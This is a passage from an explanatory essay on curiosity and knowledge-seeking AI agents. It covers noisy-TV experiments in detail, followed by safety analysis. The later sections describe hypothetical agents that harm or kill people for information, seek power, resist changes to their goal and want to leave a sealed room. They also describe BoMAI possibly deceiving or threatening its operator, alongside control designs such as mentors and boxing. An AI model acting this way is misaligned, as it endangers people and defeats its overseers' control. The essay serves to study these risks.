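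So an agent doesn't need to seek knowledge to become nearly optimal in the limit, but random exploration can be extremely slow. Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from, and an experiment requires 20 particular actions in a row that it wouldn't otherwise take. With τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each one with probability 1/2,000, so its chance of completing the sequence on any one attempt is about one in 10^66. BayesExp would plan the whole sequence and carry it out once the expected information exceeded its threshold and no other plan offered more.

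Kim and Lee name knowledge-seeking exploration as a promising next step for AIQI. The agent has beliefs about future rewards rather than environments, so its information gain would have to measure changes in those beliefs. Learning a telephone number that had no effect on reward would then give it no information gain.

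## 2017 to 2026: what happened when such agents were run

In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used AIXIjs to run small versions of AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents in a web browser. AIXIjs applies the agents' formulas to a short list of environments, because no program can compute KL-KSA's predictions over every computable environment. Researchers who train neural networks have found the same attraction to noise in agents that learn from raw images and have no list of environments.

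### The AIXIjs maze

The world in AIXIjs is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. One tile is a dispenser, which gives 100 points three times out of four while the agent stands on it. The agent can sense walls on neighbouring tiles, but it can tell the dispenser from an empty tile only by receiving points. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't value the points, but it learns from seeing them.

Aslanides tested the agents with two model classes. In the first, the agent knows the maze and the payout rate and only has to find the dispenser. Each free tile is one hypothesis, and all are equally likely at the start, so the agent can learn at most 6.6 bits. In the second, the agent starts without a map and keeps separate beliefs about each tile, because a list of whole mazes would be far too long. Even a six-by-six grid of walls and empty tiles has about 70 billion possible layouts.

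The agents planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures instead of all of them. Before each action, the program simulated 600 futures, each six steps long. It updated the agent's beliefs within each simulated future and more often tried the actions that looked promising. The discount factor was 0.99, and each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps.

### Hooked on noise

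In a test called "hooked on noise", Aslanides put a tile beside the starting position. At every step, the tile showed a random observation from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze normally.

In a second test the maze had no such tile, but the entropy-seeking agents found another source of noise. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

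| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The noise came from the dispenser, which gives reward at random. With the first model class, everything else is predictable once the agent has found the dispenser. Standing on it is then worth 0.81 bits per step to Shannon-KSA and −0.625 to Square-KSA, compared with 0 and −1 anywhere else, so both agents stay there.

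At that point KL-KSA has nothing left to learn, so all its actions have equal value and it wanders at random. Its 77 per cent therefore reflects random movement rather than a failure to learn. With the second class, finding one dispenser doesn't rule out others, so KL-KSA keeps exploring on purpose. It had visited more than 90 per cent of the maze after only 100 steps.

Aslanides attributes Shannon-KSA's poor result with the second class to the planner, which needs the range of possible utilities to set how widely it searches. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so the planner uses an assumed maximum. If that maximum is too low, the agent pursues very improbable observations, and if it is too high, the planner hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

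With the first model class, both entropy-seeking agents also collected more reward than AIXI, and this result remains unexplained. Their high reward makes sense, because the only noisy tile was also the only one that gave reward. But AIXI had the same beliefs and was maximising reward directly, so on average no other agent should have beaten it. Aslanides repeated the test with 2,000 simulated futures per action and got a similar result. The cause could have been a software bug or a quirk of the planner, but Aslanides thought both unlikely. We therefore can't attribute every difference between these agents to their utility functions.

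The algebra predicts the big difference in the noise test, and the difference also appeared in AIXIjs, with an approximate planner and a short lifetime. But the conditions favoured KL-KSA, because its hypotheses included the true maze and already described the noise correctly. Outside such a test, an agent has to work out which observations are random while it is still learning everything else.

A hand-built class also can't grow very large, because KL-KSA's planning time increases with the square of the number of hypotheses when they are listed explicitly. For the second class, AIXIjs avoided this by approximating the entropy of the agent's beliefs from only each tile's probability of being a dispenser.

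### The television in the maze

Neural-network agents usually learn a single model that predicts the next observation. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded such agents for surprise, measured as −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the next observation. This reward is Shannon-KSA's utility with one learned model in place of the mixture.

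The agents received no other reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Even so, one version scored higher than random play in three quarters of the Atari games. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Ring and Orseau had argued in 2011 that a surprise-seeking agent would have this kind of reason to survive.

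In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared prediction error as the reward. Its average has two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − true average)² + variance of the observation.

Learning removes the first part but not the second. For a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip. The agent therefore makes the same mistake as the entropy-seekers, but seeks variance instead of entropy. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm or a partial view of the world can cause the same problem even without true randomness.

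The researchers hadn't seen this happen in the games, so they built a test for it. The agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from a goal that paid a reward of 1. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

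One of the agents in this test had a filter against noise. It predicted features of the image instead of the image itself. These features came from a network trained to identify the agent's last action, so they could leave out changes unrelated to the agent. The filter failed in this test because the agent held the remote control, so its actions affected what appeared on the screen.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) changed the prediction task. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The observation fully determines the list, so the task itself contains no randomness. The second network's error is large when an observation is unlike earlier ones, so using the error as a reward favors novelty.

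An agent rewarded for novelty should eventually stop earning reward from a television with a few channels, but not from static, which never repeats a picture. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a three-dimensional maze and could watch it at any time. The television still produced the highest novelty rewards.

### Disagreement among several models

KL-KSA avoids noise by asking how far its hypotheses disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, gave a neural-network agent something similar by training five models instead of one. Each model starts with different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

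reward = average over the models of (model's prediction − average prediction)².

In unfamiliar places the models' predictions differ, so the reward is high. With enough data from a random source, all five models learn to predict its average. Their predictions of the next observation are then wrong, but they match, so the reward disappears.

This disagreement is closely related to the expected information gain that KL-KSA maximizes. If the five models have equal weight and each predicts a bell curve of variance σ² around its own best guess, the expected information gain is at most the disagreement divided by 2σ², in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and approaches this limit when the disagreement is small. The gain cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, because an observation can at most identify which of the five models is right.

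Pathak and colleagues tested the disagreement reward on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random transition, while the disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both. In a copy of Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent rewarded for disagreement did about as well as the one rewarded for prediction error without the television, and better with it.

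The agent can calculate the disagreement before it acts, just as KL-KSA can calculate its expected gain. Because of this, Pathak and colleagues could train a real robot arm more directly than by trial and error. In a test with new objects, about 67 per cent of the trained arm's actions touched an object, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for an arm trained on prediction error.

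However, disagreement about noise takes time to fade. If the models estimate a single unknown average, their variance after n observations is about σ²/n, and the estimated information is about 0.72/n bits, the same as for KL-KSA's coin of unknown bias. But a television with 10,000 pixels has 10,000 averages to learn. If the models learned them separately, a frame would still seem to offer about 7 bits after 1,000 frames, enough to distract the agent from most real experiments.

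Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, dealt with another difference from KL-KSA. Plan2Explore, an earlier ensemble method, imagines short plans and scores each step separately. A plan that visits the same uncertain corridor five times therefore gets credit for it five times. KL-KSA avoids this because it updates its beliefs within the plan. Joseph and colleagues get a similar effect by subtracting whatever disagreement the earlier steps already cover:

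reward = log(disagreement + noise − overlap with earlier steps).

The noise term is the models' typical error on past data. Suppose it is 0.1, and two steps each have a disagreement of 1. The first step scores log 1.1, or about 0.1. The second also scores about 0.1 if its disagreement is unrelated to the first's, but about −1.7 if it is identical. The lowest possible score is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The noise term keeps disagreements smaller than the models' ordinary errors from having much influence on the agent.

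They compared this reward with six others on twelve tasks, running each method five times on each task. Five tasks included random distractions that depended on the agent's actions. In the three noisy grid-world tasks, the methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded, while the new method and Plan2Explore kept succeeding. Resistance to noise therefore seems to come mainly from the ensemble.

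The correction for overlap helped most in one of the noise-free grid worlds, where the new method had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. In another noise-free task, a method that rewards varied states succeeded about twice as often as the new method. But the new method was the only one that was among the best in all twelve tasks.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

An agent could also keep a single model and subtract the noise from its prediction error. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the network predicts the variance of the next observation as well as the observation itself. ("Aleatoric" uncertainty is the part that more data cannot remove.) The reward is

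squared error − λ · predicted variance.

With λ = 1 and a correct estimate of the variance, only the learnable part of the error remains, so this corresponds to subtracting the noise from Shannon-KSA's utility. The test used six-room mazes in which one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The noise greatly reduced how many places an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, but hardly affected the agent that subtracted it.

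Later tests by other researchers were less favourable, because the agent needs a lot of data to estimate the variance. Until it has that data, it treats some noise as learnable.

*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) goes further by penalizing noise. Its reward is an estimate of what the agent can learn minus a penalty for irreducible variance. The penalty shrinks if the next few steps offer something to learn, so the agent can cross a noisy room to reach an interesting one. It also grows only logarithmically, which limits the effect of very strong noise. But once the agent had learned most of a noisy world, it could get more reward from a delusion box set to a constant signal, as could any agent that subtracts more than the noise contributes.

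### Rewarding learning progress

An agent can avoid estimating the noise by checking whether its predictions are improving. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, long before the idea of compression progress. The simplest version compares the model's error on an observation before and after learning from it.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) expect this improvement to be smaller for noise than for something learnable, but the improvement can be misleading. Suppose a simple predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each observation. If it predicts 0.5 for a coin and sees a 1, it raises its prediction to 0.55, and its error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45. A 0 would reduce the error by the same amount. The predictor appears to improve on every flip, although it learns nothing about the next one. Its improvement is always a tenth of its prediction error, so the agent ranks its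 options as a surprise-seeker would.

Bhaskara and Wang replace the single later error with an estimate from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much error will remain once the model has finished learning. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. If the critic always output zero, the reward would be plain prediction error. The critic's task is easier than the model's because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict. But it trains on the model's errors just after each update, and early on these include errors that the model could still correct.

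A limited model may never learn to predict some things that aren't random, such as the output of a pseudorandom generator. The critic counts this error as noise too, so the agent moves on to something it can learn. In a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, the method trained a more accurate model, and did so faster, than rewards for prediction error, rarely visited states or random-network novelty. Bhaskara and Wang did not compare it with ensembles because they considered only methods that use one world model.

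Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure progress on fresh observations, which avoids the coin problem. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, a second network learns what error the previous version of the model would be expected to make. The reward is

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

For a fair coin that both versions have learned, the two terms are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that a more informative observation earns a higher reward, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain.

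In a version of the digit test, their reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts predicted variance took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the two transitions differently.

They also used a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, averaging over ten runs. Their agent visited the most places both when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better than their agent, visiting 1,276.

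A third test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table gives the average percentage of cells reached over five runs.

| What the agent's reward measures | Without noise | With noise |
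|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from earlier observations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random-network novelty | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The filter based on the agent's own actions did worst under noise, as expected when an action triggers the noise. Learning progress did best, but its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs, and five runs are too few to show that it beats the ensemble, which was clearly better without noise. Learning progress does take less compute, because it needs only one world model and an error network.

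Hou and colleagues also tested six Atari settings, with and without noise, and their method scored highest in four. In Space Invaders, noise reduced their method's score by 3.9 per cent, while the score of the method that had been strongest without noise fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards are very hard to find, Hou and colleagues' method began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random-network novelty.

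### Noise that still attracts these agents

In these tests, agents usually struggle most with noise they can switch on themselves. Many methods try to filter out irrelevant detail by predicting a compressed version of each observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that these methods remain sensitive to noise produced by the agent's own actions, and describes learning a compression that resists noise as an open problem.

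Noise can also be part of the agent's environment. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), an agent designed to seek information did well in predictable mazes, but in others it fixated on walls that moved at random. It evidently estimated information poorly, since an ideal KL-KSA would soon have stopped seeking them out. Agents did better in these random worlds when they sought empowerment, or control over what happens next, although seeking empowerment alone had led to poor exploration elsewhere.

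Some agents are attracted to noise because of what they seek information about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many agents measure what an observation tells them about the current state of the world. Each throw of a fair die then provides ln 6 nats, or 2.6 bits, because the agent didn't know which face would come up, so it can keep gaining information forever by watching the die. KL-KSA gains nothing from a die it knows to be fair, but for the same reason it may have no incentive to look for an object it believes was placed at random.

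Some results are encouraging but narrow. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depends on learned representations of how states follow one another in time. The agent visited every part of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a region of random colours. The grid is large for this kind of test, but the noise stayed in one place and the agent could walk away from it.

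Most of these experiments measure coverage, or how much of the world an agent visits. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes coverage as a useful proxy that doesn't specify what an agent should learn about its world. In AIXIjs, KL-KSA could learn everything its model class allowed and still leave a quarter of the maze unvisited. An agent could also visit every place once and understand very little of what it saw.

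### Whether people watch the noise

Hou and colleagues took their idea from research suggesting that people monitor their own learning progress, which should protect them from the noisy television. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested whether this monitoring does protect them.

They analysed data from 57 people who moved through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three discs under each image. Six images formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. Fifty more formed a random region that contained no reward. One disc under the fourth image on the path led to a random image in this region. Under each image in the region, two discs led to another random image there, and the third always led back to the path.

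Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers set the probabilities so that each person would keep reaching the same one. People whose goal was worth 2 francs had reason to look for something better, while those whose goal was worth 4 francs had nothing to gain by looking.

During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps but spent more and more time in the random region. The 2-franc group kept searching just as long in later rounds. It was reasonable for them to look for a better goal, but they spent more of the search among the random images than the researchers' information-seeking agents did. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they explored less overall.

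Poor memory doesn't explain this. After the experiment, 30 of the 57 participants could reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four computer models to people's choices. One model simulated a person seeking only money, and each of the others added a second goal, either novelty, information gain or surprise. The novelty model, in which novelty was defined by how rarely a person had seen an image, fitted most participants best, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 60 per cent of choices in the last round, compared with a third for random guessing.

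With 50 images, novelty lasts a long time, because a person would still have about 18 left to see after 50 random visits. An ideal information-seeker could realise much sooner that the whole region follows one simple rule. But someone trying to learn where each disc led would have about a hundred random actions to study, and might find them informative for much longer.

The researchers caution that their models have about 30 adjustable parameters and may summarise people's choices without describing how they think. Unlike a screen of static, the random region showed distinct, recognisable images, and people chose to see the next one, which the researchers compare to changing channels or scrolling through videos on social media. The experiment shows that random novelty can hold people's attention when it offers no reward, but it doesn't show that people would watch static.

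## Whether knowledge seeking would be a safe goal

Ring and Orseau recommended the knowledge-seeking agent for building an artificial general intelligence because, unlike their other three agents, it "behaves in accordance with its design" even when it has a delusion box. Their argument is about reliability, which matters because designers can do little with an unreliable agent.

An agent that reliably seeks knowledge may still be bad for everyone else, and reliability can make a bad design worse. Such an agent has a reason to interfere with whatever it doesn't yet understand, while an agent that fakes its observations needs little from the world except its own survival.

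### People as sources of information

KL-KSA's utility depends only on how its beliefs change, so people matter to it only as sources of informative observations. It isn't hostile to them, but if a harmless experiment and a painful one offer the same information, it has no preference between them.

A harmful experiment will often yield more information than a harmless one. Suppose that a brain scan kills the person but reveals one bit for each of 100 trillion connections, and that listening to the person talk yields 40 bits per second. Eighty years of constant listening would yield about 100 billion bits, a thousandth as much as the scan. A scan that left the person alive would be even better for the agent, because it could keep listening afterward, but the agent might have to wait for someone to invent such a scan.

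One reply is that destroying something rules out all later experiments on it. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said he expected the 2013 agent to leave a source of information for a while and come back to it, which requires the source to still exist. So a patient agent has some reason to preserve what it hasn't finished studying.

This protection wears off as watching yields less new information. Suppose that watching a village gives the agent about 72/n bits on the nth day, and that an experiment that destroys the village would give 50 bits whenever the agent carried it out. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, each day of delay reduces the experiment's discounted value by half a bit. Watching gives more than that for 144 days, and then the agent destroys the village. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it waits 14,400 days, or about 39 years.

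The agent would also want resources, because more laboratories and telescopes mean more experiments. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) summarises Steve Omohundro's thesis that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power, since power makes most goals easier to achieve. This seems to apply to seeking knowledge too. Even if the supply of information is finite, discounting makes the agent want it sooner, and its utility function gives it no reason to stop early. If it ever learned everything, all its actions would have equal value, so it would have no reason to cause or avoid harm.

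Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to build an AI whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He expected a "maximally curious" AI to favour humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes this argument and replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, or learn what it wanted to know and move on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, add that happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They also doubt that anyone knows how to make an AI care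 about truth at all. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since changed its wording. SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* promises AI that will "advance human comprehension and capabilities" and doesn't mention maximal curiosity, though SpaceX's 2026 stock market filing still includes understanding "the true nature of the universe" in its mission (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The objections to curiosity as a goal don't apply directly to an AI meant to help people understand the universe.

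Some of Alexander's other scenarios depend on how one defines curiosity. In one, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom empties the solar system so that it has nothing left to be wrong about. KL-KSA would gain nothing by this, because its utility comes from learning, not from being certain. In another, an AI replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex. Shannon-KSA might well do that, but KL-KSA would not. An ideal agent would learn nothing from the simulations, because it can already work out what any program will do, but a bounded agent could. The fruit-fly objection applies to every version.

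### An agent that nobody can direct

Orseau designed the agent to work without a teacher, so nobody can use rewards to steer it towards a cure for a disease and away from trivia. Designers could still narrow what it seeks to learn through their choice of environments, but that might not make it safer. An agent whose only goal is to learn whether a vaccine works has a reason to run the largest and fastest possible trial, even on people who have not consented.

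People could instead reward the agent with information, for instance by giving it one page of an unread archive for each task it completes. This would work only as long as the agent couldn't take the archive. The designers would again have to guard a reward, although the agent couldn't forge this one.

Hibbard's suggestion of using knowledge as a temporary training goal has a similar weakness. An agent that foresees the change of goal and judges it by its present utility function has a reason to prevent it while there is still something to learn. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten argues that an owner who makes curiosity an AI's basic goal can't undo that choice, whereas the owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts cutting people up.

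### Why an optimal explorer has to try everything

Exploration can also destroy an agent. Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption. They proved that, under a condition on the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated.

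The theorem concerns any event E that the agent's history could reveal, such as its own destruction. E remains accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause E with at least some fixed probability. According to the theorem, with probability 1, E either happens or eventually stops being accessible. When E is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

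The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent keeps passing a cliff. It has jumped off three times, survived, and decided never to jump again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth jump, then gives maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it would refuse to jump there too, and would fall short of the optimum every time it passed the cliff. An agent with the guarantee can't keep falling short like this in any computable environment, so it has to jump a fourth time.

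The same argument applies after the fourth jump and after every later one, so the agent never stops jumping. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is about 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

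Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality, where the dangerous opportunity has to recur on a positive share of all steps. This result covers BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, and the one for strong asymptotic optimality covers Inq. These three agents try everything even if the assumption about maximal reward is false.

AIXI may stop exploring, as in the example of the two levers. This looked like a defect when the aim was optimality, but it may be what keeps AIXI alive. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a Bayesian agent tests an unknown action at first but gives up after a failed test at step 100, when the chance that the action will ever work is only 1 in 103. They think giving up is reasonable in a dangerous world.

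E can be any event in the agent's history, so the theorem also covers harm to people. For example, E could be an observation that would convince a doctor that a patient had died. If the agent keeps having opportunities to cause such a death, it eventually causes one.

### Whether the theorem reaches a knowledge-seeker

The theorem is about reward, so it doesn't apply directly to KL-KSA. KL-KSA also has a reason to avoid traps, as Orseau and colleagues showed, but it can never be quite certain that an action leads to one.

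Suppose KL-KSA is 99 per cent sure that a lever leads to a trap and 1 per cent sure that it does nothing. Pulling the lever would give the agent an expected 0.08 bits of information. If the agent can learn a steady 1 bit per step from the rest of the world and the discount factor is 0.9, the trap would deprive it of a discounted total of 10 bits, so it leaves the lever alone. If it can learn less than about 0.008 bits per step elsewhere, it pulls the lever.

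A version of the cliff argument shows that the agent will reach this point if the conditions of KL-KSA's prediction theorem hold and its class includes every computable environment. One of those environments copies the real world until the next jump and then shows the agent something new. Until the agent jumps, no evidence can lower this environment's weight relative to the true environment, because the two make the same predictions about everything else. The information the agent can expect to gain by jumping therefore never falls below some fixed amount. But the information that KL-KSA expects from its best plan tends to zero, which would be impossible if it kept passing the cliff without jumping. So it has to jump again, however many times it has jumped before.

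KL-KSA's aversion to traps therefore only delays the danger. The delay could be very long, since an agent with a great deal to learn would leave the experiments most dangerous to itself until last. It has much less reason to delay an experiment that endangers only people, because it may lose little future information if they die.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to have a mentor, who might be a person, explore for the agent. Their agent, Mentee, makes its own plans to gain reward but sometimes hands control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more by watching. This expected information gain covers both the environment and the mentor's habits. Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent uses it to choose its experiments.

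The boxed myopic artificial intelligence, or BoMAI, that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed uses a simpler rule. It works in episodes of fixed length, and at the start of each one it hands control to a human mentor for the whole episode with probability

p = min{1, η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The expected information from an episode is at least p times what the mentor would reveal, which is at least p²/η. The agent can't expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior, so the sum of p² over all episodes is expected to be at most η times that entropy. With η = 0.1 per bit and an entropy of 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 100, so p is expected to exceed 0.1 in no more than 10,000 episodes. As with BayesExp, the bound in the true environment is larger by a constant factor.

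Both agents therefore ask for help less and less, and eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor would. They can do better than the mentor, but neither is guaranteed to reach the optimum, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten maze in AIXIjs, where an agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward on average over 20 runs than its mentor, BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test shows that even a poor mentor can help, although this mentor's knowledge of every trap removed much of the difficulty.

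A real mentor would have to recognise danger, or at least avoid it by habit. The agent can also get into trouble when it isn't exploring. If the mentor never tries a dangerous plan, the agent may never learn that it is dangerous, and may wrongly expect it to bring a high reward. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the exploration is safe, not the agent as a whole.

As a further safeguard, BoMAI would run on a computer in a sealed room, where it would exchange text with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, so any effect it had on the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

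This works only if BoMAI's model of its situation is correct. BoMAI might instead model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, and try to trick the operator into having someone change that number later. To make such models less likely, the designers give less prior weight to models that need more memory to predict what happens within an episode. Keeping track of the outside world takes memory, so this penalty favours models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI very probably ends up using only harmless models. They have to assume that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one.

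The proof covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and the ideal agent, like AIXI, is impossible to run. BoMAI also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it received a high reward, though its designers think the operator could defeat most threats by leaving and doing nothing.

None of these measures makes a pure knowledge-seeker safe. Exploration is its whole task, so handing that to a mentor would leave it with nothing to do. Unless its utility also stopped counting at the end of each episode, it would still have a motive to leave the sealed room, because almost everything it didn't know would be outside.
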